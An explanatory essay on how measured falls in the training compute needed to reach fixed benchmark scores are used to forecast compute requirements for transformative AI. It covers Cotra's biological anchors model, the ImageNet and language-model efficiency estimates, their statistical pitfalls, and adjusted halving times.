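# Inferring falling compute requirements for transformative AI from efficiency gains on benchmarks

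## The inference from a cheaper benchmark to a cheaper transformative system

Researchers keep finding ways to train AI systems with less computation. They can measure this progress on tasks that machines can already do, such as sorting photographs into categories, by fixing a score and counting the arithmetic operations that each year's best method needs to reach it. Some forecasters apply a rate measured this way to a far more capable system that nobody has built, to estimate when someone could afford to train one. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra's median date for it was around 2050, and one of the inputs was how quickly the computation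 needed for training falls.

### Training, compute and benchmarks

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large collection of numbers called parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, gives the example of a network that learns to tell dogs from cats. Developers feed it a million labelled pictures, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely next time. The developers don't have to describe what a cat looks like, but they do have to pay for the computation, which grows with the size of the network and with the number and length of the examples.

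Compute is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation by a computer, such as an addition. A model's *training compute* is the total number of FLOP in its training run. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. People count numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

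A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The most important one here is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Benchmark scores rise both because methods improve and because budgets grow, and the score alone does not separate the two. A gain of five percentage points also means something different near the top of the scale than lower down. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) avoids both problems by fixing the score at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and counting the FLOP that later networks needed to match it. The count fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

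The *compute requirement* for a stated level of performance is the training compute needed to reach it with the methods of a given year, and *algorithmic progress* is a fall in that requirement. The name is slightly misleading, since better training data can also lower the requirement, and most estimates for language models don't separate data from algorithms. In a February 2026 survey, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, called the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" and used "software progress" instead, but the older name remains in common use.

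### From a transformation to a trainable model

Transformative AI, which Cotra defined by its consequences, has no benchmark score. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she told Filan that it would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy would double in about two and a half years instead of about 25. She deliberately left open what the software would look like, partly to avoid arguments about whether it would be a single program or could have feelings.

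However, a forecast of training compute has to be about something that can be trained, so Cotra used a proxy, the *transformative model*. This is a single trained model general enough that many copies of it, working across the economy, would cause the acceleration. It could be superhuman at some tasks and still have gaps at others. Her forecast date is when someone could afford the compute to train it. She thought transformative AI itself might come sooner, if a collection of specialised systems caused the acceleration first, or later, if the compute was available but the data and training environments were not.

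Many things go into an AI system, but Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report justified focusing on compute by pointing to the field's history. Researchers had proposed many of the successful neural network methods decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only once enough compute was available. Compute can also be measured in a standard unit, unlike good ideas.

### The biological anchors model

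Cotra's forecast, usually called the *biological anchors model*, has three parts: the compute needed for a transformative model with 2020 methods, the fall in that requirement as methods improve, and the compute that someone can afford in each later year.

Most of the report goes into the 2020 requirement. Cotra's guide was the human brain, the one existing proof that general intelligence is possible. Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s. She allowed a transformative model ten times as much, because engineers in 2020 still tended to build less efficiently than evolution. From there she got to training compute with this formula:

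training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute that the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. P is the number of parameters, for which Cotra's central figure was about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs, where K and α come from theory and from experiments on smaller networks. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H might be about a second for predicting the next word, and it might be months or years for scientific research.

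Cotra was less sure of the horizon length, H, than of anything else in the report, and thought any value from one subjective second to several years was plausible. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more compute. Her central estimates from this formula range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

She also made cruder comparisons. If training a transformative model takes about as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32, the requirement is about 10^28 FLOP after some adjustment. If it takes as much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, the requirement is about 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI's guide gives the weights: 65% on the estimates from the formula, 5% on the lifetime figure, 10% on the evolutionary one, 10% on a variant that uses the size of the human genome,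 and 10% on the chance that all of these are far too low. The distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

Affordable compute was easier to forecast because there were trends to extend. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. Both trends eventually level off, and spending does so at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Until then, affordable compute doubles 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 times a year, so it grows by a factor of about 1.87 annually. The forecast compares this rising curve with the falling requirement. Because the requirement is a probability distribution, the forecast gives a probability for each year, which reaches 50% in 2052.

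### Halving times and yearly factors

The remaining part, the fall in the requirement, fits in one line:

R(t) = R(2020) × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h)

R(t) is the compute requirement in year t, and h is the halving time in years. If h is 2, the requirement in 2030 is 2^(−5), or 1/32, of the requirement in 2020. The formula keeps h constant and puts no limit on the total fall, whereas Cotra capped it at about two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

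Some authors report halving times and others report yearly factors. A halving time of m months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/m), and a yearly factor of g equals a halving time of 12/log₂(g) months.

| Halving time | Yearly factor | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1.26 | 10-fold |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 32-fold |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 181-fold |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 1,024-fold |
| 8 months | 2.83 | about 33,000-fold |

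Percentage gains in efficiency are easily confused with percentage falls in required compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.68 in a year, each FLOP achieves 68% more than it did a year earlier, but the compute needed for the same result falls by only about 40%. "Progress of 200% a year" means that efficiency triples each year, so the compute needed halves about every seven and a half months.

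Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the compute affordable in 2020 and the compute needed for transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. If affordable compute doubles 0.9 times a year and nothing levels off, the gap closes in about 28 years if the compute requirement halves every two years, and in about 17 if it halves every eight months. The choice of halving time alone can therefore move the forecast by more than a decade.

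### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

A forecaster can instead leave the requirement at its 2020 value and count better methods as an increase in available compute. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. Affordable effective compute reaches R(2020) on the same date that affordable compute reaches R(t), so the two approaches give the same forecast. Hernandez and Brown used this idea in 2020. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and each operation did about 25 times as much by their ImageNet measure, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar calculation, in which raw compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute grows more than 10-fold a year.

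The efficiency factor is often called the *compute-equivalent gain*. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model with the new technique and C′ is the estimated compute needed to match that model's performance without the technique.

Suppose an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to score 60% on a test, and a new method needs 2 × 10^23. The compute-equivalent gain is 5. If a laboratory now uses 10^24 FLOP with the new method, its effective compute is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and its model should do as well as one trained by the old method with five times as much compute.

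The "ought to" assumes that the factor of 5 also holds at a higher score. The factor came from a comparison at a score of 60%, where the old method uses 10^24 FLOP. The claim about the laboratory's new model concerns a higher score, where the old method would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps nobody has trained an old-method model that large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the gain as a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f(10^24) = 5 was measured and f(5 × 10^24) = 5 was assumed. That assumption is probably harmless over a factor of five in compute, but Cotra's model needs it to hold over many orders of magnitude.

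### The inference and its assumptions

Researchers find that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on some benchmark halved every h years over the period they studied. A forecaster then infers that the compute needed for a transformative model also halves every h years, or at some rate the forecaster gets by adjusting h.

Any forecast of this kind assumes that a past trend will continue. Even if the conclusion covered only the years measured, it would need three more assumptions, because the efficiency gains were measured on systems that reach a given benchmark score, and the conclusion is about a transformative system.

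1. A forecaster can state the target as a fixed level of performance. AlexNet's accuracy is one: 79.1% of the time, the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Anyone can train a network and check. Cotra's transformative model is a model that would set off a doubling of the economy within a few years if someone released it today, which is at least a description of a level, but no test corresponds to it. When Cotra wrote, no system had come near it either, so R(2020) was itself an estimate, and nobody had watched it fall.

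2. The gain holds at far larger scale. In the notation above, f(C) has to stay flat between the compute of the benchmark experiments and the compute of a transformative model. Even the low end of Cotra's central range, 10^31 FLOP, is a hundred million times the training compute of GPT-3. If new methods save proportionally more in large training runs than in small ones, the true halving time is shorter than the measured one, and if they save less it is longer.

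3. The gain carries over to the abilities that the target needs. A technique can be worth a great deal on one test and nothing elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, and mention learning to use a calculator as an example of a narrow improvement. Hernandez and Brown put most of their 44-fold gain down to fairly general techniques, which favours the assumption. Yet they thought it possible that the same techniques would save little on certain reasoning tasks, and left the matter as an open question.

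If all three hold exactly, h is the same for the transformative model as for the benchmark. Cotra did not think they held exactly, and lengthened the 16 months to between two and three years for most of her anchors.

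## Measuring how fast the compute for a fixed task falls

The 16-month figure comes from one experiment on image classifiers. Researchers have since measured the same quantity in other ways, mostly for language models. Their results differ widely, partly because there is little data and partly because each method has to make assumptions about training runs that nobody carried out.

### Retraining newer models to an old score

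Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later image classifiers. They trained most of the models from public code, using the settings that came with it, and counted each model's training compute up to the point where it first matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated this compute by multiplying the FLOP used per training image by the 1.28 million images in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

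AlexNet used 0.77 billion FLOP per image and needed 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design and the cheapest they found, used 0.39 billion and needed 4. The number of images cancels, so the fall in compute is

(0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) ≈ 44

A 44-fold fall in compute is about 5.46 halvings, since 2^5.46 is about 44. Over seven years, or 84 months, that is one halving every 15.4 months, close to the 16 months the paper reports. A summary table in the same paper gives the period as six years, which would shorten the halving time to about 13 months, so the figure is not reliable to the month.

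The trend includes only models that needed less compute than any earlier model to reach AlexNet's score, which leaves out many later models. VGG-11, a 2014 network, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach that score, although it ended up more accurate. GoogLeNet, from the same year, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet.

Retraining lets the experimenter use the same images and the same test for every model, without having to guess how much compute a developer used. But the results depend heavily on the training settings. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it as training goes on. With the standard schedule, many models reached AlexNet's accuracy after exactly 31 passes, just when the rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out the drop for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured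 efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. The results also depend on when AlexNet's training stopped. It was already at 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold fall would have been 30-fold, with a halving time of about 17 months.

The figure of 44 may also be too low. Developers tune their models for final accuracy, so someone who tuned the newer ones to reach an old score quickly could probably do it with less compute. On the other hand, the figure includes only the compute for the final training run, not for the automated search that partly produced EfficientNet's design.

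Counting FLOP also leaves out much of what makes training cheaper. In DawnBench, a public competition, the cost of training a classifier to 92.9% accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only 10-fold in four years. The dollar cost also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware, which Cotra's model either includes in the price of computation or omits.

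The 92.9% target is the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, and there the halving time for FLOP was 17 months. Hernandez and Brown had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the score they chose, and the closeness of the two results surprised them. They also estimated some rates for other tasks:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Fall in compute | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
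| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

These figures are much rougher, because Hernandez and Brown worked from compute estimates and learning curves instead of retraining the systems. Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The Transformer's whole training run took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and its developers told Hernandez and Brown that it passed Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through, which gives the factor of 61. Each row compares only two systems. The Dota result is the least informative, because the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks during the original ten-month run, while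 the second run had only the final version to learn. The Go and Dota gains also each came from a single research group over a short period, and Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing them with a whole field's progress over seven years.

### Solver speeds and game ratings

Computer scientists have much longer records for some older problems, such as mixed integer programming. This means finding the best plan under constraints when some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby, chief executive of the solver company Gurobi, assembled 1,892 problems from industry and universities and compared successive releases of commercial solvers on the same hardware. Hernandez and Brown plotted the results by release date and found that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of more than 500,000-fold. Hardware improved about 1,500-fold over the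 same period.

Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby had an interest in showing progress. They also knew of no related field with a larger measured gain over the period. Bixby's time limit, however, reduced the measured gain. Each solver got at most 30,000 seconds per problem, and a solver that ran out of time was recorded as taking 30,000 seconds, which made the older, slower solvers look faster than they were.

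A later comparison found much slower progress. Koch and colleagues, as summarised in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), ran old and new solvers on old and new machines. They found that algorithms for these problems became about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, a halving time of more than three years. Progress may have slowed, or the two sets of problems may differ.

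Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, studied a wider set of problems, covering logical satisfiability, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Better algorithms typically contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Go programs gained about one stone, or one step of handicap, a year for three decades. Grace attributed roughly half of the progress in both games to hardware.

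Splitting the gains in the game records this way requires an extra assumption about how much playing strength a doubling of hardware adds, because nobody had run all the old programs on modern machines. Grace estimated that figure and credited the remaining improvement to software. The estimates for chess were very noisy. In Go, each further doubling of computation added less strength than the one before, so even a good estimate would apply only to programs of a certain level. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) later attributed between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go and three practical applications to computing power, which in most cases leaves a smaller share for software than Grace's range.

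Grace also warned that researchers tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. Results on satisfiability problems, in which a solver looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions true at the same time, support this. Solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in regular competitions, but progress looked far faster on problems that researchers had picked afterwards. ImageNet may have the same bias, since it became the standard example of progress in AI because classifiers improved so much on it. Relying on fast-improving examples would also overstate progress in algorithms generally, since Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 survey by Sherry and Thompson in which around half of all algorithm families had seen little or no improvement.

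### Fitting a model to published results

Retraining is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for the largest models. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to the results that developers have published. This covers many more systems, but separating the effect of better methods from that of larger training budgets depends on the form of the statistical model.

Erdil and Besiroglu did this for ImageNet, starting from a dataset of 124 published models. They assumed that accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and that both grow at a steady rate as methods improve. For compute, the relationship is

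effective compute (in logarithms) = constant + a × (year − 2012) + c × ln(compute)

They estimated a at 0.159 and c at 0.154, so another year of research improves accuracy as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. The halving time is ln 2 × c/a, or about 8 months at these central values. When they refitted the model to resampled versions of the data, the halving time averaged 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside that interval.

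Erdil and Besiroglu also tested how far the answer depends on the score, and were less reassured than Hernandez and Brown:

| Share of images for which the first guess is right | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

AlexNet gets about 63% of the images right. An older method might need an enormous amount of compute to get 88% right, or might never get there. Nearly all the progress at that score then looks like progress in methods, and the halving time shrinks towards zero.

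They thought this was one reason why their estimate was faster than 16 months, since AlexNet's score is an easy target for modern methods. That can't be the main reason, though, because their own halving time at 60% is already under eight months. They also suggested that retraining misses improvements in the software that runs neural networks on chips. Faster software doesn't change the number of operations in a training run, but it shows up as an efficiency gain in one of their two ways of estimating compute, which multiplies a published training time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed rate of use.

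For language models, the standard reference became Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with their scores on three standard collections of text. The score was pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. They started from an established formula for how loss falls as a model and its training data grow, and added terms for the passing of time:

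L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The exponents α and β describe how much a model gains from more parameters and more text, while a and b describe how much it gains from being newer. A and B are constants. Parameters become more useful at a rate of a/α a year, and text at a rate of b/β. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up, and the halving time for compute is

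h = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The estimated time for the required compute to halve was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave a similar estimate of 7.8 months, with a wider interval from 1.5 to 17.6.

If the rate Ho and colleagues estimated held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They were wary of this number. No pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, although that isn't very surprising, since few early researchers would have trained the older kinds of model on huge amounts of compute.

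A harder problem is that compute budgets grew as methods improved. When newer models are nearly always bigger as well, the data contain little information about which change made them better. For example, Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis on the roughly half of the data that remained after they left out all models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The central estimate hardly moved, at 8.8 months, but the interval became so wide that it included no progress at all.

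### Developers with better methods

Another weakness of the formula above is that it treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods, so that a university group and a leading company differ only in how many parameters and how much text they use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this is false and can bias the result, because developers know roughly how good their methods are, for example from small experiments, and choose the size of their training runs accordingly.

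Two companies in the same year may use methods of different quality, so that one needs four times as much text as the other to reach the same loss. If a fit treats their methods as equal, the extra text appears to have made no difference, and the fit underestimates the benefit of more data. Since models improved over the years as datasets grew, the fit then attributes too much of that improvement to the passing of time and overestimates how fast methods progressed.

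The bias can also go the other way. If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the benefit of those methods to scale and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill proved that, under mild conditions, the direction of the error depends only on whether better methods tend to be used with larger or smaller datasets, and found plausible arguments for both. Companies that are good at collecting data may well be good at developing methods too. But a company whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a bigger training run.

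One comparison suggests that the published rate is too fast. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed and vary the amount of text, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since β is in the denominator of b/β, an estimate nine times too low makes data efficiency appear to grow nine times too fast. If the same error applied to parameters, the halving time would be more than six years instead of eight months. Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first-pass estimate because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

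Whitfill also ran a simulation using the real dataset sizes and dates, with the true rate set at 45% a year. The fit returned 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of methods and the size of datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Later evidence suggests that language models differ a great deal in how efficiently they use compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The language models were released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the fit estimated a separate efficiency level for each major developer. The most efficient developer used its compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did.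 Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

With these differences in the model, the progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the earliest and latest groups of releases. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is roughly 3.5-fold a year, a little faster than Ho and colleagues' rate. This answers part of Whitfill's objection, since a developer that is always ahead no longer distorts the trend. However, a developer that changes the size of its runs whenever its methods improve could still distort it, and the 41-fold spread is easily wide enough to include this effect.

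The same data yield very different estimates if one ignores the fit and looks for the model that reaches a fixed score with the least compute. For a score of 15%, corrected for guessing, Mertens and colleagues found that the lowest compute fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

### The range of current estimates

Epoch AI's February 2026 survey is by Anson Ho, one of the two lead authors on the 2024 language-model study. Ho accepts that Whitfill's argument is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to that study. The study's original halving time of 8.4 months means that the compute required falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. The survey gives a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 64, recalculated on updated data.

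Across all the studies of pretraining that Ho collected, the error bars for the yearly fall in compute extend from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, which means halving times from seven years to a month and a half. Some of the studies fit a statistical model, while others pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and fit a line through the points. The second approach needs fewer assumptions about how compute turns into performance, but there are often only a handful of points, and a single pair can give an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that continued for a year, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

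The newer estimates are mostly higher than those from 2022 and 2024. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got the figure in its title by looking for the model that reached a given capability with the least compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, also gave a higher estimate than earlier work. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length, is hard to account for in any of these estimates because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it.

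Ho's own best guess, meant to include post-training, is that the compute requirement falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold a year, the requirement halves every 3.6 months, and the interval corresponds to halving times of about 2 to 12 months. Even the slowest rate in the interval is faster than the halving every 16 months measured on ImageNet.

This is a judgement about conflicting evidence, and Ho says it may change from day to day. One simple check gives a lower number. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing the two with other models in the family suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. At the high figure of 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier.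 Ho does not think the two designs differ by nearly that much. Better training data probably accounts for a large part of the difference.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware. For the rate of efficiency progress, it still draws on the older figures from Erdil and Besiroglu and from Ho and colleagues. Estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude, and in Tadepalli's simulations the rate accounts for more of the uncertainty about the outcome than all the other inputs combined.

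### A score that some system has already reached

Researchers can only measure the fall in compute for a level of performance that some system has reached. The ImageNet measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier methods, which would have needed far more compute to reach the same accuracy, if they could have reached it at all. Hernandez and Brown thought this omission probably made their 44-fold figure a serious underestimate of progress in image classification. To illustrate, they guessed that DQN, a 2013 system for playing Atari games, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to match AlphaGo at Go if its developers had simply made it bigger.

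A few of the solver records show when a problem was first solved. In a table that Grace reproduces, the best solver of 1994 ran for more than 3,000 seconds on one satisfiability problem without solving it. A solver took 0.21 seconds in 1996, and 0.01 seconds by 2001. The gain was thus at least 14,000-fold in the two years in which the problem became solvable, and 21-fold in the next five. A record that began in 1996 would include only the 21-fold gain. This case does not establish a general rule, because the researcher who compiled the table chose problems that showed fast progress, and it isn't clear what hardware the solvers ran on.

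Once a model has reached a given score, developers can also save compute through distillation, in which they train a smaller model to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example in Epoch AI's survey, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counted by itself, it looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but it required BERT to be trained first. A developer trying to surpass the best existing model has no better model to imitate.

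## Setting a rate for a system that does not exist

Anyone who applies these measurements to a transformative model has to decide whether its compute requirement falls at the measured rate, faster or slower. Cotra chose a slower rate, as did Epoch AI and Tom Davidson in two later forecasting models that resemble hers.

### Cotra's reasons for a slower rate

Cotra started with two halving times from Hernandez and Brown, 16 months for ImageNet and 13 months for mixed integer programming. She added a range of 13 to 36 months from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report. Christiano knew Grace's 2013 study and thought its results were consistent with that range. Cotra didn't analyse the study in detail. Grace had written most of it before the deep learning boom, and its results were hard to convert into a fall in compute for a fixed task.

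She then considered why these figures might overstate progress towards a transformative model. One reason was that benchmarks are narrow and have a simple measure of success, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody can do that for a system defined by its effect on the world economy.

The objection that direct optimisation inflated the ImageNet figure is weaker than it first appears. Researchers competed for higher final accuracy, and few had any reason to care how little compute a 2019 network needed to match a 2012 score. The 44-fold saving in compute was largely a by-product of that competition. Optimising for accuracy could still have inflated the figure if changes that raise accuracy usually save compute too, but VGG-11 shows that they don't always.

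Cotra's next reason was that progress would have to come through proxies. Researchers can't try a new method on a transformative model to see whether it saves compute. They can only develop methods for systems such as image classifiers and language models, and hope that the savings carry over. Some of the savings would probably be lost, but Cotra did not estimate what fraction. If the requirement for a transformative model falls at two-thirds of the measured rate, the halving time rises from 16 months to 24. If it falls at one-third of the rate, the halving time rises to 48 months.

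She also thought that a transformative model might need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. This would slow the fall in total training compute only if at least one part lagged behind the others, perhaps because fewer researchers worked on it. Suppose each of the three takes a third of the compute, and the shares add up. If the compute for every part halves every 16 months, so does the total. If the compute for motor control halves only every three years, the total falls 27-fold in ten years instead of 181-fold, equivalent to halving every 25 months. If motor control doesn't improve, the total falls only threefold. The size of the slowdown therefore depends almost entirely on how far the slowest part lags.

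Cotra lengthened the measured halving times by judgement, without calculating the adjustment from these considerations. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" about how much to lengthen them, and that some readers would think it more reasonable to shorten them. She also warned, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said she had spent less time on this than on any of the model's other three main components. In her post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described the numerical estimates in general as "very much in flux".

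### Halving times for the six anchors

The result was a separate halving time for each of the six ways of estimating the 2020 requirement:

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Compared with 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2.6 times as long |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 3 years | 2.25 times as long |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 2.25 times as long |
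| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1.5 times as long |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 2 years | 1.5 times as long |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 1.5 times as long |

The anchors with the lowest requirements have the longest halving times. Cotra reasoned that if 2020 methods could train a transformative model with relatively little compute, researchers would have less room to improve them. For the same reason, she limited how far each requirement could fall. Her reasoning about halving times is sensible, but it is based on the anchors themselves and not on any measurement of past progress.

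The average halving time, weighted by the probabilities she gave the anchors, is about 2.4 years. That is an efficiency gain of about 33% a year, compared with 68% at the ImageNet rate.

These halving times cover only steady, incremental progress. Cotra separately considered breakthroughs that could make a transformative model broadly feasible when it had been practically impossible. She allows for them in her spreadsheet by lowering the probability that all six anchors are too low, from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100.

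### The medium-horizon network in 2030

The medium-horizon network is the most useful anchor to work through. It assumes a model about as powerful as the brain that must learn from feedback arriving over roughly hours or days. Cotra gave it a weight of 30%, more than any other anchor, and Astral Codex Ten reports that her estimates barely change when this anchor is used alone.

With a 2020 requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP and no floor, the requirement in 2030 is

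R(2030) = 3 × 10^34 × 2^(−10/h)

where h is again the halving time in years.

| Halving time | Halvings in ten years | Total fall | Requirement in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Cotra) | 5 | 32-fold | 9.4 × 10^32 |
| 16 months (ImageNet, unadjusted) | 7.5 | 181-fold | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 8 months | 15 | about 33,000-fold | 9.2 × 10^29 |

Cotra's adjustment makes the 2030 requirement almost six times as large as it would be at the unadjusted ImageNet rate. This difference is small in a model whose anchors differ by many orders of magnitude, but it grows every year because the adjustment changes the rate at which requirements fall. By 2050, the two halving times would give requirements that differ 181-fold.

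The 8-month halving time is close to the central estimates later published by Erdil and Besiroglu for vision and by Ho and colleagues for language. It gives a compute requirement for 2030 about a thousand times smaller than Cotra's two-year halving time does. If the compute developers can afford doubles 0.9 times a year, growing budgets and cheaper chips would take about 11 more years to make up the difference.

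Horizon length was the input that worried Cotra most. The medium-horizon network needs about 3,000 times as much compute as the short-horizon network. By 2030, the choice between halving times of eight months and two years matters nearly as much as the choice between those two anchors. Cotra nevertheless based the halving times on a quick judgement, after discussing horizon length in detail.

### Epoch AI's transfer multiplier

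Epoch AI made the adjustment explicit in a 2023 forecasting model based on its Direct Approach, which extrapolates from how language models improve with scale rather than from biological comparisons. The approach estimates the compute needed to train a model whose output on a task such as writing a scientific paper is so close to an expert's that a human judge would have to read a great deal of it to reliably tell the two apart. The forecasting model then compares that requirement with projected effective compute.

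The starting rate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image classifiers. It is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which means a halving time of nine months. A second parameter, the domain transfer multiplier, converts this into a rate for potentially transformative models:

rate for transformative models = rate for computer vision × transfer multiplier

A multiplier of 1 would leave the rate unchanged. Epoch AI gave the multiplier a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with mean −0.410 and standard deviation 0.488. The median multiplier is therefore e^(−0.410), or about 0.66, which lowers the rate to about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year and lengthens the halving time from 9 months to about 13.6.

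The central 80% of the distribution runs from about 0.36 to 1.24, which would put the halving time between 7 and 25 months even if the vision rate were known exactly. About a fifth of the probability is above 1, where transformative models improve faster than image classifiers. The distribution is more informative than Cotra's single halving time for each anchor because users can see how unsure the forecasters were and change the number.

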